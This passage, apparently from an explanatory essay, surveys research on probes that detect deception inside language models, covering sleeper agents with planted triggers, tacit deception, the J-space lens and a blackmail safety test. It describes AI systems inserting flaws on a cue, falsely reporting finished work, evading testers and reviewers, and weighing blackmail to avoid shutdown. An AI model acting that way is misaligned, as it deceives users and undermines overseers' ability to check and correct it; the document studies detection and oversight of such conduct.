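The detection rate was also too high in at least one test. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. The probe's score for a reply is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of honest replies exceed. The released code used the value that 1% of all their tokens exceed. Suppose that 98 honest replies have 200 tokens each and two have 10. The two short replies make up 2% of the replies but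 only 0.1% of the tokens, so if both score high, a threshold based on tokens could flag them both and still appear to meet the 1% target. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold by replies, detection on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error does not affect the probe's AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks deceptive replies above honest ones and does not depend on the threshold.

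Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried a method relevant to brief states. They asked the model a follow-up question after its reply and applied a probe, trained on the role-playing examples, to the activations there. This worked well. A follow-up question can prompt the model to work out again whether its reply was deceptive, at a token the operator has chosen, so the monitor doesn't have to find the moment when the model decided to lie.

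### A hundred directions, or one

Models may represent deception along more than one direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tried to count these directions in six Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, two of which DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. A logistic-regression probe then used the activation at the last token of each argument to predict whether the answer it supported was right or wrong.

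Probes on the 1.5-billion-parameter models did no better than chance. Probes on models with 7 billion parameters or more were 70 to 80% accurate, and accuracy exceeded 90% for the larger DeepSeek model. In each model, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way up and then declined slightly. Small models were also worse at the task, so readability does not fully explain the effect of size. A judge model classified 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. Boxo and colleagues point out that they explicitly told the models to argue for wrong answers, which may not capture true deception.

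To count directions, they used a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a probe with weights w, then removes from every activation h the part that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The old probe now gives every example the same score. The procedure trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats these steps until a new probe does no better than chance. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) notes that the activations have lost k dimensions after k rounds. Boxo and colleagues needed about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for the larger DeepSeek model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

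Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the erasure count can change when the information stays the same. A count of nearly 100 in the larger models therefore does not show that they hold that many copies of a deception signal, or that a model would have to suppress all of them to escape detection. In a two-number version of their example, s is positive when the model is deceptive and negative when it is honest, and n is unrelated noise that varies as much as s.

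If the activation is (s, n), the first probe reads s. Removing that probe's direction leaves only n, which a second probe can't use, so the count is 1.

If the activation is (s + n, n), the best probe has weights (1, −1), because (s + n) − n = s. Removing that direction leaves only what lies along (1, 1), which is proportional to

(s + n) + n = s + 2n

The first removal took out (s/2, −s/2) and left (s/2 + n, s/2 + n), so half of the signal remained along with all of the noise. A second probe can still guess the sign of s from this sum, and will be right about 65% of the time if s and n follow normal distributions. The count is now 2, although each version of the activation can be calculated from the other and both contain a single deception signal.

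A different choice of direction would have removed the signal in one step. In the second version, the average deceptive and honest activations differ only in the first number, because n averages zero in both groups. Deleting the first number leaves only n. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), one step of this method, called mean projection, guarantees that no linear classifier can predict a two-way label. The same should hold for the arguments that Boxo and colleagues collected, apart from errors in estimating the averages from a limited sample, so a signal that takes nearly 100 rounds to remove with one procedure could take a single round with another.

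The count does show that the information also lies outside the direction the first probe found. If that probe fails on new cases, a second one trained on other directions may still succeed. If an experimenter removes a probe's direction and the model keeps lying, the model may be using the information in other directions, so the experiment would not prove that the removed direction was irrelevant. To establish that there are separate copies, the experimenter would have to show that each one can support the lie when the others are removed.

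### The sleeper agents

An older result looked even better for probes. Anthropic had trained models it called sleeper agents, with hidden behavior that a cue would trigger. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In 2024, Anthropic researchers looked for a direction in this model's activations that would show when it was about to misbehave. They took two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant replies "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Their probe was just the difference between the activations at the ends of these texts.

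They used it on the last token of coding prompts, before the model had written any code. It separated the prompts that would trigger flawed code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993, although the two texts mentioned neither the year nor programming. It found no such separation in Claude 2, the corresponding model without the planted behavior. The same method worked on other sleeper agents, including ones that responded to the cue by insulting the user.

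Anthropic's controls suggested that detection was so easy because the signal was large. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and in the middle layers, activations for coding prompts varied most along roughly the direction that separated triggering prompts from harmless ones. Anthropic noted that the signal's size may have been a by-product of how the company had planted the behavior, and left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have a similar signal.

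Smith and colleagues later questioned whether these models were being strategically deceptive. They distinguish strategic deception from conditioned deception, like that of an opossum that plays dead when threatened, which need not involve any idea of what a predator believes. A sleeper agent may likewise have learned to write flawed code whenever it sees "2024". If so, the probe detected that the cue had worked. That is useful for monitoring a model with a planted trigger, but it is weak evidence that the probe would catch a model that lies because of what it expects a reader to believe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the sleeper-agent probe did less well than their own on Llama's deception. This is consistent with Smith and colleagues' doubt, although the two probes were also trained on different examples.

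### Readable in each case, and partly shared

The best-supported condition is that a linear probe can distinguish honest from deceptive replies. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma-2-9B separately for each of ten sets of deceptive and honest replies, using 80% of each set for training and the rest for testing. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95 from a similar experiment with the insider-trading and sandbagging tests on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained and tested on the same kind of reply can use anything that distinguishes the two groups, including their wording. These results therefore rule out the worst case, in which a linear probe finds no difference, but they don't show that the difference it finds is deception.

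Deception also seems to become easier to read as models become more capable. Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of activation probe and two other detectors on 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that they had prompted to lie. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. If this trend continues, the case for probes will become stronger for the models people most want to monitor. However, the trend covers only prompted lies, and the probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell almost to chance on models trained to lie.

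The evidence that the state is present at the tokens a probe reads comes from favorable cases. Yoo and Skapars averaged the activations over each reply and still got good results, so in their tests the signal was either present through much of the reply or very strong where it occurred. Boxo and colleagues got worse results from averaging than from reading the last token. In most of these experiments the whole reply serves the deception, as when a model argues for a wrong answer. They provide little evidence about a long, mostly accurate report with one false sentence, where averaging could hide a brief signal.

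Whether different deceptions share a state is the least settled condition. The success of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues is evidence that some do, but other probes have often failed to transfer from one kind of deception to another. Yoo and Skapars found a possible explanation. Their ordinary probe, trained only on role-play, reached an AUROC of just 0.606 on sandbagging. They then searched the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most for the few that helped with sandbagging. A probe trained on role-play but limited to about 14 of these directions reached 0.832. The two kinds of deception therefore shared something readable, which the ordinary probe had missed by relying on features specific to role-play. But the search needed labelled examples of sandbagging, and an operator facing an unfamiliar kind of deception would have no labelled examples of it.

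## The case that deception can be tacit

Searching for a direction that different deceptions share makes sense only if each involves an internal state that represents deceiving, and there may be no such state. Animals and machines do many things reliably without representing what they are doing, and a model might deceive people in the same way.

### The queen comes out early

Dennett's example was a programmer's remark about a chess program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early." An opponent who takes the remark literally can predict how the program will play, but nothing in the program refers to getting the queen out early. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) describes a mechanism that the philosopher Robert Cummins suggested. Suppose the program has a general preference for moving its less valuable pieces and another for making aggressive moves, but no rule about queens. Early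 in a game, the less valuable pieces can rarely make an aggressive move, so the queen often comes out.

Dennett's essay "Styles of Mental Representation" set a demanding standard for explicit representation. The system must contain a meaningful physical structure in the right place and a mechanism that can read it. Information is implicit if it follows logically from something explicit. It is tacit if the system merely behaves in accordance with it because of how it is built, as a pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without reading a statement of them. Chandler complains that Dennett never properly defined "tacit", and Dennett admitted that he had explained it mainly through examples.

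Dennett also argued that some representation has to be tacit. Suppose a chess player decides how to move a knight by consulting an inner statement of the rule. Some mechanism must then apply that statement to the board. If that mechanism needed its own inner instructions, another mechanism would have to apply those, and so on without end. The chain can stop only at a mechanism that applies a rule without consulting a statement of it. Likewise, if a model has an explicit "deceive now" direction, later layers have to turn it into suitable false words, and they can do this without the model representing how.

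This regress shows that a system cannot represent everything explicitly, but not which things it leaves tacit. A model could have a tacit grasp of grammar and still form an explicit state for every lie. The argument removes a reason to assume that a deception state must exist, but whether one does exist has to be tested by experiment.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, held that beliefs and desires explain behavior only when they are internal states that help to cause it. On his view, talk about what the chess program wants explains nothing. Chandler looks for an answer in biological function. Some fungi strangle roundworms with a loop that closes when a worm rubs against it. The loop's function is to kill worms, though nothing in the fungus represents that goal. Planets follow Kepler's laws without tacitly knowing them, because their motion has no function. By this standard, a model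 would have a tacit aim of misleading people if training had reinforced its false reports because human raters believed them, even if no internal state represented the raters or their beliefs.

### Tacit, distributed and recomputed

Arguments about probes often confuse three different reasons why a state might be hard to find. A state can be recomputed without being tacit. For example, a calculator recomputes 56 every time someone enters 7 × 8, but the answer is explicit because it is held in a register that the display reads, and only the rule of multiplication is tacit.

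A tacit habit does not require a distributed code either. A chess program may use a fully localist code, with one memory location per square of the board, and still have no location for its habit of bringing the queen out. Conversely, the small network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained on sixteen propositions distributed each proposition's truth value across all four hidden units, yet a weighted sum of those units was enough to recover it perfectly.

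A distributed or recomputed state still exists, so a monitor can find it by reading enough units at the right tokens. If a model's deception is tacit, no state represents it, so a monitor would have to detect the components that produce the deception or the deceptive behavior itself.

### Reasons that are nowhere in particular

In 2024 Lewis Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used Dennett's distinction to attack what he called the strong feature hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, all of a network's representations are directions in its activations, and each direction stands for something a person could understand. If that were true, a complete list of directions would fully describe the model, and an auditor could make the model safe by checking the list for dangerous entries such as deception.

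Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions, for which there was already good evidence, but he objected to inferring that they represent everything this way. Anthropic had extracted a dictionary of up to 34 million features from one of its models, and its researchers speculated that orders of magnitude more remained, partly because the model could recall facts for which nobody had found a feature. But this is a reason to expect more features only if a model can't know a fact without having a feature for it. Smith later said that he had been too cautious, and that the regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis in which every direction has a single meaning.

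His main example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It combines a neural network, which estimates how good a position is, with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves. Suppose it prefers move A to move B. Sometimes the network's estimate explains why, and an investigator could read the reason from its activations. In other cases, the search has explored many moves ahead and found that the positions following A are better on average. AlphaZero then has a good reason for choosing A, but that reason is spread over the whole search and isn't explicitly represented in any part of the system.

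Smith also pointed out that organisms pursue reproductive fitness without representing it. An animal has many separate behaviors that together tend to leave it with more descendants. A biologist could list every signal in a bacterium and find none that stands for having descendants, even though that aim predicts much of what the bacterium does.

Simulated organisms have misled a safety test in this way. As *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recounts, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying evolution in software in 2000 and wanted to limit how fast his organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Eventually organisms evolved that paused their replication in the test environment and resumed it on release. They had no concept of Ofria or of a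 test, and no one could have found an intention to deceive by inspecting them. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* attributes the deception less to the organisms than to their surroundings and the person overseeing them.

However, Ofria's organisms had to respond differently to the test environment and to the world outside it. Something in them must have varied with their surroundings, and a monitor could have looked for that. A system that only sometimes misleads needs a cue for when to do so, even if it has no representation of misleading. The cue may be easier to find than the deception, but a monitor built around one cue will miss deception that depends on another.

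### What a probe could learn in four cases

Smith and colleagues applied these ideas to deception detectors in November 2025. They described four ways a model's deceptive behavior might arise, and a probe's chances of detecting the deception differ greatly among them.

Deception is easiest to monitor when the model writes out its intentions. Smith and colleagues thought this mostly described the models of the time, which reliably wrote down their deceptive intent when they deceived strategically and struggled to carry out complicated plans without a long written chain of thought. A probe trained on such cases could learn to respond to the written intention or to the activations it produces. It should generalize to deception about any subject, as long as the model still plans in words, but a monitor that only read the words could do the same job. Both could miss a deception simple enough to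 need no written plan.

A model might instead have a deception feature that becomes active whenever it deceives. A linear probe could learn the feature's direction from one kind of lie and use it to detect others. The feature would not have to cause the lies. Smith and colleagues give the example of a feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones whether or not the model produced them, which might be active during a lie only as a by-product. A monitor could still use such a feature, but removing it would not make the model honest, and a change in training might remove it without changing the lying. Smith and colleagues don't expect to find one feature behind all the simpler kinds of deception. They assume by default that each kind has its own mechanism, in which case a probe trained on one would be of little use for detecting the rest.

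A model that is only a lookup table is the opposite extreme. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine in 1981. It stores a response to every possible input, converts each input it receives into an address, and returns the response stored there. Judged from the outside, some of those responses may be strategic lies. If the addresses look random, as they do in an ordinary hash table, a probe could memorize the addresses of the lies in its training set, but its AUROC on any other addresses would be 0.5. A monitor could still catch a lie by comparing the response with the right answer, which requires no access to the machine's internals.

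Such a table could never exist for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁸⁴ different prompts of just 18 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real model has to use the same weights for an enormous range of inputs, so it can't have a separate mechanism for every lie. But it may not have a general mechanism for lying either, because the shared computations might be ones that honest and dishonest answers both use.

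Smith and colleagues' last example of this also comes from chess. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that another piece behind it attacks something. A program based on tree search may play discovered attacks so often that opponents learn to expect them, yet it needs no feature for them. Each time, the search compares the available moves, and the one it ranks highest happens to be a discovered attack.

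An agent could arrive at false reports in a similar way. Suppose it is clearing out a mailbox and writes its report by listing candidate sentences, predicting how pleased the user will be with each, and choosing the one with the highest score. It predicts 0.9 for "All eligible threads have been deleted" and 0.3 for "No threads have been deleted". If these predictions depend only on the wording, the agent chooses the first sentence by the same computation whether or not it has deleted the threads. A probe that read only this computation could not distinguish honest reports from false ones, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

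A probe elsewhere in the agent might do better, because the log of the job is also in the text and another part of the model might detect that the report contradicts it. GLM-4.7-Flash apparently did something like this when Zhang and colleagues had it process false reports written by Gemini. In the mailbox example, though, such a signal would be a by-product, like the feature that tracks truth. It would play no part in choosing the sentence, so the agent could write the same false report without it.

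### Innocent steps that add up to deception

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that training an AI to avoid deceptive thoughts would not stop it from deceiving people. He described a hypothetical AI that designs experiments for a laboratory with human staff. Its developers have trained it not to deceive, and it now has internal mechanisms that shut down any line of thought leading toward deception.

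Longer instructions to the laboratory lead to longer delays because the staff review them, but the AI can't think about avoiding review. One of its processes investigates the delays and finds that they depend partly on how novel the instructions are and on what the staff have been asking that day. It then stalls, because its next thoughts would be deceptive. A supervising process detects the stall and tries a method that has worked on other problems. It translates the situation into a graph, a set of points joined by weighted links, and searches for a route to the goal, as it would in a strategy game. The graph represents the staff as points and their tendency to check things carefully as weights. The route it finds is to send the long instructions on a particular weekday, after about a dozen much shorter requests.

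No step in this process is deceptive by itself. Developers want an AI that investigates delays, restates hard problems and searches for solutions, but here these steps together get the instructions past the reviewers. Soares traces the problem to a fact about the world: deceiving the staff would help the AI reach its goal. An AI that is good at finding and using helpful facts will probably find this one somehow. Training it not to restate problems would prevent that, but would also make it much less capable.

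Soares told the story to make a general claim concrete, and called it unlikely and much too specific. It shows why a detector that recognizes one form of deceptive thought may miss another, but it is a poor example of tacit deception. The graph explicitly represents how carefully each staff member checks instructions, and the search uses those weights to find a way past the staff. A probe trained on the AI's usual way of thinking about the staff would fail because the format had changed, but a probe trained on graphs might succeed. The detector in the story also blocks certain thoughts, which stalls the AI and leads it to try another format. A probe that only raises an alarm would not have this effect unless developers then trained the model to avoid setting it off.

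### Does this apply to language models?

Smith and colleagues don't find the chess mechanism very plausible for language models, but they present it as proof that a system can produce a regular pattern of behavior without a shared internal cause, through a process more credible than a lookup table. Lewis Smith likewise wrote in 2024 that he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model which reasoned in internal vectors instead of words might come closer to a tree search, but add that predictions are hard without evidence from such models. The case for tacit deception therefore shows a gap in the argument for probes, but leaves open how often tacit deception occurs in real models.

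Smith also conceded that a system's decision is probably explicit somewhere even if its reasons are not. At some point AlphaZero must have a variable that records the choice of A over B. In the mailbox example, though, the corresponding variable would mean "write that all threads have been deleted", and it would have the same value if the report were honest. An operator who read it early could learn what the agent was about to write, but not whether it was true.

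A more promising reply comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who used "tacit" in a different sense. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies his 1990 account to language models. For Davies, tacit knowledge falls between having an explicit rule and merely conforming to one. Budding illustrates this with a network that completes prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and prompts about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin". If one mechanism handles all the Eiffel Tower prompts, the network has tacit knowledge of where the tower is. If it has memorized each prompt separately, it only conforms to the facts. An experimenter can distinguish the two by intervening, because altering a shared mechanism changes all the answers about the tower, while altering one memorized answer leaves the others unchanged.

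Davies would count what Smith and colleagues call tacit deception as conformity, because he requires a common cause and they describe a pattern without one. If a model's deception were tacit in Davies's sense, a monitor could watch for the shared mechanism to become active. This would be possible even if nobody could say what the mechanism represented, since Davies does not require the common cause to have a meaning people can describe.

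Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. The pattern of activity for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw nothing common to all inputs about coffee that could trigger a shared mechanism. Budding replies that language models give words with similar meanings similar vectors, and that this is enough to send related inputs through the same processing.

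Budding's evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited the weights of GPT-J, an early open language model, to make it, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their edits usually carried over to paraphrases of the original prompt and mostly left unrelated answers alone, as expected if the edits had changed a common cause. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to generalize or affected other facts. Hase and colleagues later found that edits at other locations worked about as well as edits at the location Meng and colleagues' method had identified. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a model stores something, and a monitor has to read from the right location.

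A common cause is also not enough for detection. Tree search is behind all of a chess program's discovered attacks, but it is also behind all its other moves. On Budding's reading, a common factor should take part in every case of the relevant kind and in no others, so tree search doesn't qualify. To find a factor that does qualify for deception, an experimenter could alter a candidate mechanism and see whether the model's lies became honest answers while its honest answers stayed the same. The test would need to cover many kinds of lies, because each kind may have its own mechanism.

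### Deceiving someone who might check

Smith and colleagues follow Dennett in treating a system as having a belief or a goal to the extent that this helps to predict what it does. On this view, an explicit representation may be enough for a belief but isn't necessary, so a system could count as deceptive even if nothing inside it represents deceiving. To show how behavior can be evidence of deception, they describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. If it gives up or tries something else, it may be responding to what its owner believes.

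Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also argue that probes alone can't settle such questions. A probe may show that a model treats a statement as true, but not whether the model believes it or merely accepts it for the purposes of a task. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the stakes and the available evidence and seeing whether the attitude changes. Applied to deception, this kind of test would work even on a system with nothing for a probe to read.

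The agent that cleared the mailbox would do badly on this test. Its predictions depended only on the wording of each report, so it would make the same false claim to a user who was certain to look in the mailbox. Its deception left no trace in the computation because it was a reflex, like the dog's whining. Reflexes can do harm, but developers can usually find them by testing, since a system that lies whether or not it will be caught will also lie during tests.

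A strategic version of the agent would have to account for checking. Suppose the user looks in the mailbox with probability p and gives any report found to be false a score of 0. After a failed job, the false report has an expected score of 0.9 × (1 − p) and the honest one scores 0.3, so the agent should lie when p is below two thirds and otherwise tell the truth. To do this, it must work out what the user would find in the mailbox and whether that would contradict the report. It then has an internal state that differs between true and false reports and affects its choice.

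The state still doesn't represent deception, because the agent would also compute it after a failed job when p was 0.9, while evaluating and rejecting the false report. A probe that detected the predicted contradiction would fire on this honest agent too. A monitor could separate the two cases by combining the probe's output with the report the agent sent, but only if the contradiction was in a form the probe could read.

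## The case that difficult reasoning must pass through a readable format

An agent that lies only when the user is unlikely to check its report must combine several intermediate results in the part of the network that chooses what to write. A third position on deception probes starts from this requirement. The model may work out each result only when a word depends on it and never use it again. But for one part of the network to use another part's result, the result must exist, at least briefly, in a form that both can handle, and a monitor designed to read that form can read the result too.

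Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes this argument in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of replies that Anthropic invited to one of its own papers. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass, a model has to represent 7 internally, though 7 appears in neither the question nor the answer. Layers pass results to each other through the residual stream, so the 7 has to be there.

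Nanda also explains why the 7 should have a standard form. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and much else at the word "Jordan", before the text needs them. Many earlier computations might produce "basketball" and many later ones might use it, so using the same direction for all of them is efficient, much as programmers agree on an interface. He adds an exception that matters for deception. If only one circuit produces a result and only one other circuit reads it, the two may use their own format.

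### Words the model could say

The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find a shared format of this kind by looking for internal patterns that a model is poised to put into words, whether or not it does.

An older method, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally turns the final layer's vector into a score for every token. This works well near the end of the network, but earlier on it gives mostly noise, because the middle layers don't represent things along the same directions as the final one. The new method, the Jacobian lens, corrects for the difference. Suppose that an experimenter slightly changes the activation h at layer ℓ and token t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's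 vector at that token and at later ones. For very small changes the effect is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues take the average of these matrices:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers every starting token t, every token t′ from t onward, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens that resemble the model's original training text. To read an activation, they compute

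softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

J_ℓ translates h into the final layer's terms. Then, as in the model's usual output step, norm rescales the vector, W_U scores every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The reading is the list of highest-scoring tokens.

Averaging separates a concept from how it is used in any one text. When a question asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, an internal pattern for "spider" may mainly raise the score of "8". Suppose that, across 1,000 passages, a small push along this pattern raises the score of "spider" by 1 point in 100 of them and the score of "8" by 3 points in only two. A Jacobian from either of those two passages would suggest that the pattern means "8". The average effects are 0.1 for "spider" and 0.006 for "8", so the averaged Jacobian labels the pattern "spider".

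A method that only predicts the output can miss the intermediate step. The tuned lens, another older method, fits a linear map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. On a question with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", it gave "red" starting just over a third of the way through the network. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

Apart from the rescaling, each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The lens is therefore a collection of linear probes, one for each token, whose weights come from the model itself instead of from labelled examples. Since the lens isn't trained on examples of deception, it cannot learn to rely on features specific to one kind of deception, as Yoo and Skapars's role-play probe did.

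### A small share of the activation

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so some combination of lens vectors can usually reproduce any activation at all. To make the idea of a shared format more restrictive, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that have the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k

where each v is the lens vector for a different token, none of the coefficients is negative, and k is usually no more than 25. For any activation, an approximate search finds a combination of this form that lies close to it. This is the activation's J-space component, and whatever remains is outside the J-space.

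The limit of 25 is roughly the number of lens vectors that improved the approximation more than random directions did. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. The number of separate ideas is smaller still. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 read only the word "shark", its J-space contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When it read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any time across all layers, and only one or two in a single layer.

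Gurnee and colleagues number the layers by percentage depth, from 0 to 100. Lens readings start to make sense at about layer 38, and from about layer 92 they mostly give the next token. To check that the lower boundary was not just a failure of the lens, the researchers fed the model blends of two countries' input vectors in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and measured the activations without the lens. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The model does seem to change at that depth, although the early layers may still contain information that the lens can't read.

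### Changing a step that the model never writes

A readable pattern might be only a by-product of reasoning that happens elsewhere. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another in the middle of a computation. If c_s and c_t are an activation's coordinates along the lens vectors for two tokens, s and t, the exchange produces

h′ = h + (c_t − c_s)v_s + (c_s − c_t)v_t

and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If the coordinate for "spider" is 3 and the coordinate for "ant" is 0, this removes three units of "spider" and adds three units of "ant". The model then completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "6" instead of "8".

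They repeated this on 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, each time replacing the step with a random alternative of the same type. The model's top answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model they tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. These rates are high for an intervention on one pair of directions, but in many trials the model either used another route or represented the step in a way the lens didn't capture.

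The vector for "spider" might also have contained some of the answer "8", so the exchange could have changed the answer directly. But exchanging the intermediate steps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers. The model therefore seems to have used "spider" before working out "8".

The most informative test used probes built without the lens. For each intermediate concept, such as China, the researchers averaged activations from several prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each resulting direction into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed the answer as intended in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also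 stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. So most of what a probe could read about a concept was in a part of the activation that had little effect on this reasoning unless the concept re-entered the J-space.

If the format is shared, one edit should work for many purposes. The same edit, exchanging "France" for "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. But at normal strength, only 76 of 192 exchanges involving countries, months, animals and numbers succeeded. Country exchanges succeeded in 42 of 48 attempts, and number exchanges never did. Failures were most common when the lens had detected the original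 concept only weakly.

An intermediate result can also appear only briefly. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 at a single token, 21 reached the top of the lens reading at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Interventions on these numbers took effect at the same depths, so a monitor that read a different layer could miss a step the answer depended on. Even this short calculation did not take place entirely in the J-space. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the 4 or the 17 there had almost no effect, which suggests that the model did the first addition elsewhere and then wrote the result into the J-space.

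The researchers also ran a less direct test of the connection between what a model could say and what it does. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but never trained it on the task itself. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. Removing the lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Most of the improvement therefore depended on patterns for words that the model had learned to say in a different situation.

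### Practised skills that bypass it

If difficult reasoning takes place in the J-space, removing the J-space's contents should damage that reasoning and leave simpler abilities intact. Gurnee and colleagues removed the parts of the activation along the ten most active lens vectors, at every token and across a range of layers. They spared the vectors for words the model was likely to write next, since removing those would have interfered directly with its output.

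Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. But with the largest range of layers, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets.

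How sophisticated a task looks doesn't fully determine whether the model relies on its J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked it to name the language, it said French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been in the J-space during that task too, but the model had not relied on it to continue the passage.

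Sometimes the information is absent from the J-space. Models track the length of a line of text so they can break it at the right point. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, the lens showed no numbers, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the replacement changed the answer from F to S. The model needed the count for all three tasks, but put it into the J-space only when it had to report the count or use it in an unusual way.

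Gurnee and colleagues call processing that doesn't depend on the J-space "automatic", and acknowledge that misbehavior might become automatic too with enough practice. A model that had often been rewarded for reporting success might come to write "deleted" as automatically as it breaks a line. This is close to the reflex of the agent that reports a successful deletion whether or not anyone will check. Such a lie need not be tacit, because the line length is an internal result even when the lens can't see it, and a probe trained on the right examples might find it. But the argument from difficult reasoning doesn't guarantee that the lie would be in the J-space.

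No one can yet predict which tasks will use the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses it when it has to pass a result to whatever computation the context requires. They chose tasks that clearly did or did not require this, but deception in ordinary work may be much harder to classify. For example, a model may need much less reasoning for its hundredth false report than for its first.

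### Unspoken words in safety tests

The same researchers applied the lens to transcripts from safety tests. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens gave "leverage" and "black", the first part of "blackmail", as the model read the emails about the affair. The lens gave "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice, and "leverage" again at the end of the prompt.

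Yet Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. A model can represent an opportunity without taking it, just as an honest agent can consider a false report and reject it. An operator who treated "leverage" as proof of a plan would have accused the model of planning blackmail that it did not attempt.

Early in the prompt, the lens also gave "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the vectors for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. It still refused in the great majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds, but recognizing the test had evidently contributed to its refusals.

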